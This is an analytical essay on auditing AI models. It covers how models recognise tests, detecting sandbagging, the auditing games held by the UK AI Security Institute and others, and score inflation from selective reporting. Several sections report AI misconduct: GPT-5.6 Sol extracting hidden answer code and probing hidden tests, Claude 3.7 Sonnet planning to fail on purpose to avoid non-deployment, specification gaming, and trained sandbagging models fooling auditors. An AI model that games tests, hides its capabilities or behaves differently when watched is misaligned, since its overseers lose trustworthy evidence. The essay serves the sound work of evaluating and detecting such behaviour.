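An assistant that slightly dislikes complying almost never passes, because it has no reason to want a deployment in which it mostly complies. An assistant that slightly likes being deployed, even to do honest work, never defects. Nobody can measure a model's $u$ to within a hundredth, so auditors cannot use the game to get a pass rate for a real audit.

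Kovařík and colleagues took a version of their game from *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024). That paper proves that enough tests will almost surely catch a misaligned system that would rather be rejected than comply, and that the tester can induce a system with the opposite preference to always comply. These results support testing in general, but they require tests that the system can't distinguish from reality. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that institutions already rely on the same assumption when they run simulated tests.

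Rejecting a model after one defection also assumes that an aligned model makes no mistakes. An honest assistant that accidentally wrote vulnerable code once in 1,001 tasks would pass exactly as often as the strategic one with $u = 0$, so a clean record would not distinguish them. Kovařík and colleagues consider a misaligned assistant that can do harm in ways the company fails to notice or mistakes for honest errors. This assistant would never truly comply, because it could do subtle harm at no risk.

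### When the model can sometimes tell

Real models probably fall between full recognition and none. In a further version of the game, each task either gives the assistant no clue or contains an unmistakable sign of where it is. Let $Q_t$ be the share of tests with such a sign and $Q_d$ the share of real tasks with one. A misaligned assistant complies when it knows it is in a test and defects when it knows it is in use. In the notation above, Chen and colleagues' result for its chance of complying when it sees no sign is

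$$\pi_0 = \frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{1}{(1-u)(1-Q_d)} \;-\; \frac{1}{N+1}\cdot\frac{Q_t}{1-Q_t}$$

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. The table applies it to 1,000 tests with $u = 0$ and adds the earlier cases.

| What a misaligned assistant does or knows | Chance of passing | Chance of misalignment after a clean record | Vulnerable code in 10,000 uses, if deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
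| Defects on 1% of tasks regardless | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Recognises nothing | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Recognises 90% of tests but no real tasks | 37% | 27% | 100 |
| Recognises 1% of real tasks but no tests | 100% | 50% | 100 |
| Recognises everything | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

If an assistant recognises 900 of 1,000 tests and behaves well on those, it can only be caught defecting on the other 100. It can then defect ten times as often on tasks it is unsure about and still have about the same chance of passing as if it recognised none of the tests.

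Recognising a few real tasks weakens the evidence more. The assistant can comply whenever it is unsure and defect only when a task must be real, so it passes every test but still defects on 1% of real tasks. With 99 or more tests, its behaviour no longer changes, so going from 100 tests to a million would neither catch it nor reduce the harm. With fewer than 99, adding tests makes it behave better in use but also makes it more likely to pass, from 43% of the time with 10 tests to 61% with 50.

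If the assistant loses a tenth as much from complying in use as it gains from defecting, waiting for a clear sign is worthwhile only when at least 9% of real tasks contain one. If fewer do, enough tests will still catch it. Chen and colleagues also show that enough tests will expose a system that dislikes complying, as long as every clue it might meet in real use also keeps appearing in tests. An auditor could therefore gain more from copying the distinctive features of real use into her tests than from running more tests without them.

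Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming payoffs. A model that always behaves well and one that does so only under observation can produce the same test record, and no finite number of tests can distinguish them as long as the tests are recognisable as tests. He derives an upper limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and use, based on how much information about the setting is available inside the model where it makes its decisions. The model must behave the same in both settings if none of this information is available there, and may still do so if plenty is.

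Santos-Grueiro also tried to remove that information by training open models to ignore the setting. This reduced the bad behaviour he had built into them. But in some cases an activation classifier could still detect the setting, and in others the behaviour came back as he increased the training pressure.

### How well models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts of chats and agents' coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a test suite or a live product. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

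The reported measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

An AUROC gives a rough estimate of the recognition rate in the probe A table. If the scores of test and real transcripts followed bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUROC of 0.89 that mistook 5% of real uses for tests would recognise 54% of tests. At an AUROC of 0.76, it would recognise 26%. Even at 54%, one pass on probe A would lower the evaluator's estimate of the chance that the model has a fault from 50% to 39%, so tests would keep some evidential value. The conversion doesn't show how often a model meets an unmistakable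 sign of real use, and that frequency had the larger effect in the game.

The results also depend on which question the researchers ask. GPT-5.4 almost never identified an evaluation when asked about the motivation behind transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, but it did so more than 89% of the time when asked where the same transcripts came from. Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model because a fixed set understated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08.

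The identity of the model that wrote a real-use transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in scores, although it should explain none. Every model in the comparison rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. An evaluator who took real examples from one company's models and tests from another's could mistake a difference in style for evaluation awareness. Public transcripts may also differ from any company's actual traffic, and nobody has checked whether the models answered the questions honestly.

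In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On 500 chat transcripts, 24 of the models did better than chance. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, and making it ten times larger raised it by about 0.07.

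Much of the models' ability to distinguish tests from real use was recognition of format. One set of prompts combined test-like and casual formats with test and real purposes, so that format no longer revealed purpose. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, and a version of Gemma 2 that had scored 0.676 on the chats fell to 0.508. However, the models' internal activations held more information than their answers did. Rewording another set of questions cut the same model's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, but an activation classifier could still separate the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly.

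Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across the models. Only one of the 15 correlations between the measures was statistically significant, and they conclude that the measures capture at least three weakly related abilities. With about 35 models, a correlation below roughly 0.33 would not have reached significance, so some of the measures could still be modestly related. But a high score on one measure is a poor guide to the others, so an auditor who finds that a model can't classify transcripts has not shown that it lacks the information to behave differently in a test.

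### From recognising a test to behaving differently

EvalDetectBench measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked. It doesn't measure whether the model considers this unasked, or whether it then acts on the answer. In the probe A example, if a faulty model recognises the test with probability $r$ and then hides the fault with probability $s$, it fails with probability $0.9(1-rs)$. With $r = 0.9$ and $s = 1$, a pass provided no evidence. If $r$ stays at 0.9 but $s$ falls to 0.1, the faulty model fails 82% of the time, and a pass lowers the probability of a fault from 50% to 17%. An auditor who discounted every result from a model with high evaluation awareness would therefore discard useful evidence.

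Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a transcript in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet read that scoring well on biology questions would prevent its deployment, and planned to get some wrong on purpose. It then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of ethical behaviour and gave the correct answers. It may have passed only because it recognised the test, so the result is weak evidence of what it would do if it thought the situation was real.

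Nayan and colleagues added different descriptions of the situation to the same harmful requests. On average, 35 open models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, and 13.2% when it mentioned that a grader would assess the answer. Calling the situation hypothetical made little difference on average but raised one model's compliance by 30 points. These experiments show that models respond to what a prompt tells them about the setting, but not that a model would notice a test unprompted. A model may also reasonably consider a hypothetical request less harmful than a real one.

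Changing a model's internal state gives more direct evidence. When researchers pushed the activations of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters towards the pattern for evaluation, it complied with harmful requests 7.5 points more often, and when they pushed them towards the pattern for deployment, it complied 7.5 points less often. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. A test that this model recognised would therefore make it look more dangerous than it is, whereas auditors usually fear that a model will look safer when it recognises a test.

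### One model, three time horizons

A model can also look for a way to score well on a test without doing the task. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models chances to do this in eight settings, including sales records and customer service. Every frontier model they tested took some of these chances in most of the settings. In four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning for reasoning increased how often the models did this by 32% to 170%. Telling models not to do it reduced the rate but did not eliminate the behavior.

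METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found so much cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not settle on a measurement of the model's 50% time horizon (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

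METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did so more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others its intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

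| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest and lies far outside the lowest estimate's interval of 5 to 40 hours. That interval covers sampling error under one scoring rule, but not uncertainty about which rule to use. More runs would narrow each interval without bringing the three estimates together. Combining the two estimates that have intervals by inverse variance, on a logarithmic scale, would give about 91% of the weight to the 11.3-hour estimate because its interval is narrower. But the narrower interval is not evidence that counting cheating as failure is the right way to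 measure ability.

A model's measured success rate depends on how the evaluator scores cheating. In a hypothetical set of ten attempts at a long task, a model solves it honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The evaluator wants to know how often the model would have succeeded if it had not been able to cheat. If it cheats only when it is stuck, the answer is 20%. If it cheats to save effort on tasks it could solve, the answer could be as high as 70%. Discarding the runs gives the right answer only if the model cheats equally often whether or not it could have succeeded. When METR discarded such runs, it also had no data left for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

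METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. METR also found the open cheating partly reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because those models could have learned to hide their misbehaviour. A drop in detected cheating has the same weakness as a pass on probe A, because an honest model and one that conceals its cheating would both produce that result.

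### What success and failure establish

Kovařík and colleagues note that test results can give a lower bound on a model's capability even if the model recognises every test. Such a model can fail on purpose, but it can't choose to pass a task beyond its ability. Suppose a capable model passes a hard security task 80% of the time when it tries, and an incapable one passes 1% of the time by luck. The table gives the likelihood ratios for the hypothesis that the model is capable.

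| Behaviour of a capable model | Ratio after a success | Ratio after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Always tries | 80 | 0.20 |
| Fails on purpose 90% of the time | 8 | 0.93 |

When a capable model would usually hide its skill, a success still raises the probability that the model is capable from 50% to 89%, but a failure lowers it only to 48%. Repeated failures are no more informative than one if the same concealment causes all of them.

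This lower bound holds only if the evaluator excludes cheating. If an incapable model could pass 8% of the time by cheating undetected, a success would no longer favour either hypothesis. Leaked answers and lenient tests weaken the bound in the same way. If METR found all the cheating, its usual method supports a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol of at least about 5 hours, the lower end of the interval. The model's time horizon could still exceed the upper end of 40 hours, because that figure is based on runs in which the model cheated or may not have done its best.

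For the evaluator with servers to protect, the 50 security tasks that the model passed are therefore stronger evidence than the 50 it failed. If she reads the successful runs and finds them genuine, she can conclude that the model is able to do at least about 40% of such tasks, the lower end of her interval, but not that it is unable to do the rest. In the refusal test, the harmful answers are stronger evidence than the refusals, because they show that the model can give such answers, while some of the refusals may occur only in tests. She should be more cautious about estimating how often the model would give harmful answers in use, since it may also behave worse when it treats a scenario as a simulation than it would with real users.

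## Detecting models that answer differently under test

A model that hides a skill or a bad habit during tests can still get an ordinary average score, but its individual answers may look unusual. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the item values from their study of eight safety benchmarks to try three checks on individual models. An outside auditor can run all three by sending a model questions and marking the answers, but each check needs different records to compare those answers with.

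| Check | Records needed | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-fit | Item difficulties and discriminations | Changed behaviour on some items | The same change on every item |
| Ability shift | An earlier estimate of the model's ability | A change across the whole benchmark | Small changes, and concealment that had already begun at the earlier test |
| Response comparison | The model's stored answers to the same items | A different model under the same name, even one of equal ability | Concealment that had already begun when the auditor stored the answers |

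### An improbable pattern of answers

Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a set of passes and failures is for a test-taker of the estimated ability. Psychometricians use them to look for fraud and careless answering. A student who solves the hardest problems but fails the easiest has an odd pattern even if the total is average. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, describes one of the most popular of these statistics, $l_z$:

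$$l_z = \frac{\sum_j (x_j - P_j)\,w_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,P_j(1-P_j)}}, \qquad w_j = \ln\frac{P_j}{1-P_j}$$

Here $x_j$ is the mark on item $j$ and $P_j$ is the chance of passing it at the estimated ability. The weight $w_j$ is positive for items the model should pass and negative for items it should fail, so failing an easy item or passing a hard one lowers the total. The denominator is the total's standard deviation, so a very negative $l_z$ means the pattern of marks is much less probable than usual.

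In a hypothetical test of ten items with equal discrimination, a model has a 90% chance of passing each of five easy items and a 10% chance of passing each of five hard ones. The table shows three ways to pass five of the ten items, all of which give the same estimated ability.

| Easy items passed | Hard items passed | $l_z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.05 |
| 3 | 2 | −3.16 |

If a sound model passes five items, there is about a 23% chance that four are easy and one is hard, so that pattern is no reason for suspicion. The chance that three are easy and two are hard is only about 1%.

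The auditor also needs a cutoff for flagging low values of $l_z$. Sinharay explains that textbook cutoffs flag too few test-takers when the ability estimate comes from the same answers, because $l_z$ then varies less than a standard bell curve. Under that curve, 10% of sound models would fall below −1.28. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead took their cutoff from 171 real models. Of those models, 10% had an $l_z$ of −0.87 or lower, so they flagged any run in that range.

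The check was tested on 196 items from HarmBench, where a model passes by refusing a harmful request. A system prompt told the model that it was being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution, so sandbagging made it look safer than it was rather than less capable. Some models applied the extra caution to every item (uniform sandbagging). Others applied it only in their weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

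| When the model is more cautious | Runs | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category | 31 | 90% |
| Only after a trigger phrase | 30 | 97% |
| On every item | 31 | 35% |

A selectively cautious model refuses some requests that most models would answer, but answers others that most would refuse. A model that is more cautious on every item gives much the same pattern as a naturally strict model, so $l_z$ often stays normal. Person-fit detected uniform sandbagging in 70% of runs when the prompt offered an incentive, but in 18% to 20% under the two other wordings.

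These rates are rough because there were only about 30 runs of each kind. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval around the 90% would extend from about 75% to 97%. However, the check seems to work with fewer than all 196 items. With 100 items and the plainest prompt, it flagged all 11 runs in which the model was cautious only in its weakest category.

An improbable pattern can have innocent causes. *A Short Note on Aberrant Responses Bias in Item Response Theory* lists seven behaviours that can produce one in people, including cheating, guessing, extreme creativity and a gap in one sub-skill. A language model with uneven skills, or one that favours option A, could fit poorly without hiding anything. According to *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion*, $l_z$ is also most sensitive to random answers and less sensitive to other odd patterns,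 such as giving the same response throughout.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) examines another check on answer patterns, one that neuropsychologists use to find patients who fake memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right by guessing. Someone who gets only 10 right probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But when the researchers told small language models to underperform, the models shifted towards certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. If the right answers are spread evenly across positions, a model that always picks A gets about 25%, so its score looks like guessing.

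### Changes from earlier results

Comparing a model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate can reveal the uniform sandbagging that person-fit misses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated each model's ability from 40 items and flagged any change larger than a test of that length could produce by chance. Uniform caution raised the estimate by a median of 1.69 units, which would raise the chance of passing an item with a discrimination of 1 from 50% to 84%. The check flagged 84% of the uniform runs.

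Selective sandbagging moved the ability estimate by only 0.24 to 0.35 units. Forty well-matched items with a discrimination of 1 give a standard error of 0.32, so a test that short could easily miss such a change. Flagging a run when either person-fit or the ability check raised an alarm caught 94% to 97% of each kind of sandbagging. The 10% false-alarm rate applies to person-fit alone, and adding the ability check can only increase it. If the ability check raised false alarms independently at a rate of 5%, the combined rate would be 14.5%.

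The ability check also needs a baseline from a test in which the model answered as it normally does. A new model has no earlier estimate, and a model that was already cautious in its first test will show no change in its second. A change between tests may also mean that the developer made the model safer.

Stored answers help tell apart two models that have the same ability. A 40-item ability test could not separate 41 of 8,911 pairs of models on any benchmark, but the models in those pairs still received different marks on a median of 1,052 items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put 500 selected questions to 16 online model services again and compared the marks with the stored ones. They identified 13 of 14 distinct models but could not separate two catalogue entries that appeared to offer the same model.

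A model's new answers won't always match its stored ones. The median share of items on which repeated runs disagreed was 2.8% for Do-Not-Answer, where a classifier marks the answers, and 25% for TruthfulQA, where marks depend on how closely an answer resembles a reference. One service's marks on TruthfulQA differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compare this with a 2.0% baseline from resampling and conclude that the model's behaviour had changed. The 33.6% figure looks less striking next to the 25% median, so an auditor should measure how often repeated runs disagree on the same items under the same marking method.

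### An auditing game

All the sandbagging models in these tests had been instructed to sandbag, and none had been trained to avoid detection. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their checks might miss a model with such training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks.

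Two of the five were sandbagging. They performed at their full level only when the input contained a hidden key, which the blue team did not have. With the key, the red team could verify that each model still had the ability it was hiding. The other three were sound. The red team had also given some of the models odd but harmless habits to confuse the blue team. The blue team could compare each model with a weaker one it knew was sound, but could not try to identify the original model behind each entry.

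In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activations. In the second, it had another 80 and could also train the models. The table shows the probability of sandbagging that the blue team assigned to each model.

| Model | Actual behaviour | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
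| Oak | Sandbags on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling every model sound would have got three right. After the first phase, the team reported that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The team's probabilities may be somewhat exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for a sound one.

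Broadly, the red team won by making concealed ability look like ordinary weakness and making models that hid nothing look suspicious. Cedar made the kinds of mistakes a weaker model makes, and the blue team found nothing odd in its transcripts. Yew was the weak comparison model, altered to look larger, so the blue team expected it to perform better and mistook its failures for sandbagging. One automated reviewer treated Baobab's score of almost exactly 50% as a sign of deliberate calibration.

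Changing the prompt did not distinguish sandbagging models from sound ones either. Sound models sometimes improved just as much, even when the added text was unrelated to the task. Activation classifiers for deception indicated a problem with Cedar, but they also raised false alarms over the harmless habits, and the blue team did not trust them enough to change its verdict.

Nobody tried $l_z$ in the game, but it would probably have missed Cedar, whose passes and failures were meant to resemble those of a weaker model. Comparing Cedar's results with an earlier honest estimate of its ability could have exposed it, but the rules didn't allow that kind of comparison. In an easier trial game, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and wrongly accused none of the three sound ones. Taylor and colleagues found sandbagging easier to detect in models instructed to underperform than in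 models that had learned to imitate a weaker one. The detection rates of 90% and 97% may therefore be much higher than an auditor would achieve against a developer who wants to deceive them.

The game is also limited as evidence because it had only one blue team, and both sandbagging models in the final came from the same base model. These models were trained directly to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about when to do it. A model that had to work this out in its written reasoning might be easier to catch.

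### Restoring performance and proving concealment

The blue team's best method was to train a model repeatedly on one correct solution to a task and then test it again. This revealed Cedar, whose scores rose even higher than they did with its hidden key. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's task, but later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The key raised that score by only 13 points, so some of the improvement from training was probably new learning or better use of an ability that Oak wasn't hiding.

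Sound models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, and the known sound model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models rose to nearly 100% on noughts and crosses because their opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the winning moves.

An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do needs it to perform at its best, so it doesn't matter to her whether these gains came from a model that was holding back or one that just needed an example. But to prove concealment, she has to show that a sound model would not have improved as much. Suppose that training raises the score by at least 10 points for 95% of sandbagging models and 30% of sound ones. Such a gain has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 and would raise a 5% probability of sandbagging to only 14%.

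*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that the evaluator may not know the model's true capability. In experiments, researchers can measure the hidden capability with a key, but an auditor of a real model has none. Asking the model directly is also unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly described itself as sandbagging in three of its answers, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in six.

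Later work has made more progress on restoring performance. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) changed models' internal activations instead of training the models. In eleven models with hidden keys, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagging and honest performance. But the required change depended on whether the sandbagging came from prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which an auditor may not know.

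*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* found that training can stop a model from sandbagging even when the supervisor can't fully check its answers, if the training combines demonstrations with reinforcement learning. According to MATS, a research programme that lists the study among its fellows' work, the method relies on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. Otherwise the model can perform well in training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. A model that does not improve with training may therefore still be hiding capabilities.

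### What a flag is worth

Suppose 5% of the models an auditor examines are sandbagging, and her check catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Of 1,000 models, 50 are sandbagging. The check flags 45 of them and 95 of the other 950, so only 45 of the 140 flagged models, or about 32%, are sandbagging. In odds form, she starts at 1 to 19 and multiplies by a likelihood ratio of 9, which gives 9 to 19.

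The table shows how the answer changes with the starting probability and with the detection rate. The false-alarm rate is 10% throughout.

| Probability before the check | After a flag, 90% detection | After no flag, 90% detection | After a flag, 35% detection | After no flag, 35% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% | 16% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% | 47% | 15% |
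| 50% | 90% | 10% | 78% | 42% |

The 35% columns correspond to uniform sandbagging, where a clean person-fit result is weak reassurance. If a developer trained a model to sandbag so well that the check flagged it no more often than a sound model, neither a flag nor a clean result would change the probability that it was sandbagging.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few cases. At a 5% starting probability, perfect detection would raise the probability that a flagged model is sandbagging from 32% to only 34%, while a false-alarm rate of 1% would raise it to 83%. A stricter cutoff reduces false alarms but also misses more sandbagging. The auditor can instead follow up a flag with a different check. If the second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent, two flags would raise the probability to 81%. Running person-fit again would help much less, because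 a model flagged for uneven skills would probably be flagged again.

Expert judgement can be weaker evidence than these figures. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged research transcripts and 17 of 49 sound ones, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If 1% of transcripts were sabotaged and the auditors flagged each kind at the same rates, about 1.6% of their flags would be correct.

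The starting probability is a judgement. CMS's *New Frontier AI Trends Report released*, a law firm's summary of findings by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that models sometimes sandbagged when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet that they tried to do so spontaneously. This finding supports a low starting probability for an ordinary model, although it may not hold for newer models. A higher probability is justified if the developer has a strong reason to hide a capability.

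A 32% probability is far too low for a public accusation, but it may be high enough to delay a deployment. If a miss is 15 times as bad as a false alarm, the earlier 6% threshold applies, and the evaluator would hold back a flagged model even though it is probably sound.

### Changing the weight of the score

After a flag, the evaluator can widen the score's error, retest the model or set the score aside. Suppose a flagged model scored 50% on a capability benchmark, with a standard error of 5 points. The evaluator puts the chance of sandbagging at $q = 0.32$ and thinks that a sandbagging model would be hiding $\delta = 20$ points. Her expected true level and its variance are then

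$$\hat{T} = x + q\delta, \qquad \mathrm{Var} = \sigma^2 + q(1-q)\delta^2$$

which gives 56.4% with a standard error of 10.6 points. If she combines this estimate by inverse variance with another that has a standard error of 4, its weight falls from 39% before the flag to 12% after it. This helps only if the model was not sandbagging on the other test as well. She should also report the two possibilities behind the average, since the model's true level is probably near 50% or near 70%, and a decision may depend on which. On a refusal test the correction would go the other way, because concealment raises the score.

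If only some answers look suspicious, an auditor can reduce their influence instead of discounting the whole score. *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* describes Huber weights, which give an item a weight of 1 if $|a(\theta-b)|$ is at most 1 and a weight of $1/|a(\theta-b)|$ otherwise, where $a$ is the item's discrimination, $b$ is its difficulty and $\theta$ is the model's ability. An unexpected failure on an item with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty three units below the model's ability would count a third as much. This limits the effect of a few deliberate mistakes on easy items, but it can't correct uniform sandbagging, which makes the ability estimate itself wrong.

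Auditors could base retests of AI models on a procedure for human tests. College Board's *SAT Score Validity Process* says the organisation holds a questioned score while it investigates. If it finds substantial evidence against the score, the student can cancel it, ask for further review or retake the test under secure conditions. The retest confirms the original score only if the two are within 90 points of each other in each section. If an AI model passes about half the tasks in each of two sets of 100, sampling error alone could produce a difference of about 14 percentage points.

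A supervised retest can expose a student who cheated, because the student will struggle to repeat the high score, but a sandbagging model can repeat a low score on every retest. A retest of a model should therefore change something that might have caused the concealment. The evaluator can use new tasks in a setting that looks more like real use or, if the developer allows it, train the model briefly on correct solutions. If the score rises after training, the evaluator should plan for the higher level of ability, whether or not the model was sandbagging before.

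Setting a score aside gives it a weight of zero, as if its error were infinite. ETS, which runs licensing exams for teachers, cancels a score only if there is substantial evidence against it and no member of its review panel dissents. That rule protects test-takers from unfair accusations. The consequences of a mistake are different for an auditor deciding whether to trust a reassuring score, and she could reasonably set it aside on weaker evidence if she can't retest the model. She would then rely on what she knows about comparable models and on the individual results that sandbagging cannot explain.

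## Weighting results that a developer may have selected or tuned

Even if the developer's score of 93% on a safety test it chose is accurate, the developer may have tested several versions of the model and reported only the best one, or trained the model to do well on that test.

### How choosing the best version creates bias

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model that are all equally good, with a true level of 70%. It tests each on a separate sample of items, with a standard error of 2 points, and reports the highest score. Each score is unbiased on its own, but the highest of the ten is usually a lucky one. Messing gives the average excess from reporting the best of $K$ versions as

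$$\mathrm{E}[\max(Z_1,\ldots,Z_K)]\cdot\sigma$$

where the $Z$s are independent draws from a standard bell curve and $\sigma$ is the standard error. For ten versions the first factor is 1.54, so the reported score is 3.1 points too high on average.

| Versions tested | Average excess in standard errors | Average excess if the standard error is 2 points | Chance that the 95% interval contains the true level |
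|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 78% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 | 8% |

The published interval does not show this bias because its width depends only on the pass rate and the number of items. A developer would publish the same margin of plus or minus 3.9 points after testing one version or a hundred. A longer test reduces the excess, but it narrows the interval by the same proportion, so the chances in the last column do not change.

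If all the versions answer the same items, part of the error in their scores is common to all of them and doesn't affect which one scores highest. When their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the excess in the best score is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten scores is 2.2 points too high instead of 3.1.

A fresh test removes the bias but keeps any real improvement. The developer or evaluator fixes the chosen version and then runs it on new items, whose errors are independent of the choice. If the versions' true levels had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten independent scores would be about 4.4 points above the average version, half from real quality and half from luck. A fresh test would remove only the half from luck. An evaluator should not average the old and new scores equally, because that would keep half of the bias.

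Searching for a good prompt creates the same problem. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the best prompt's score on the items used in the search from the performance that the search would deliver on new items. Its method fixes a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of items in two, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them.

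Selection can inflate the top score on a leaderboard even if every developer submits only one model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect for 173 models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly drew about 270 tasks at random, ranked the models again, and measured how far the winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on all 500. After scaling the excess to the full benchmark, they lowered the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. This 0.9-point correction is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

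Xu and colleagues checked the method on 14 benchmarks by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. But the method uses only the models on the leaderboard, so it cannot correct for versions a developer tested privately and never listed.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, scores models using its users' votes between pairs of anonymous models. A 100-point lead over another model corresponds to winning about 64% of votes against it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

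*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Chatbot Arena let developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. In a sample of comparisons collected between January and March 2025, the paper traces 27 private versions to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google, but none to academic laboratories. According to the conference abstract, the developer with 27 private versions then made one model public, which ranked second.

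Singh and colleagues also submitted two copies of the same Cohere model without telling the site that they were identical. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of the study. It says that the testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions if there was capacity. It also points out that the intervals around the identical copies' scores overlap. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so a 17-point gap between them is ordinary noise, but a developer who always published the higher of two such scores would still gain about 6 points on average.

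The size of the advantage is less certain. In a summary, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but in the main text they report about 50 points from 20 versions. LMArena objects that these gains depend on an arbitrarily chosen spread between versions. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which falls to zero as new votes arrive.

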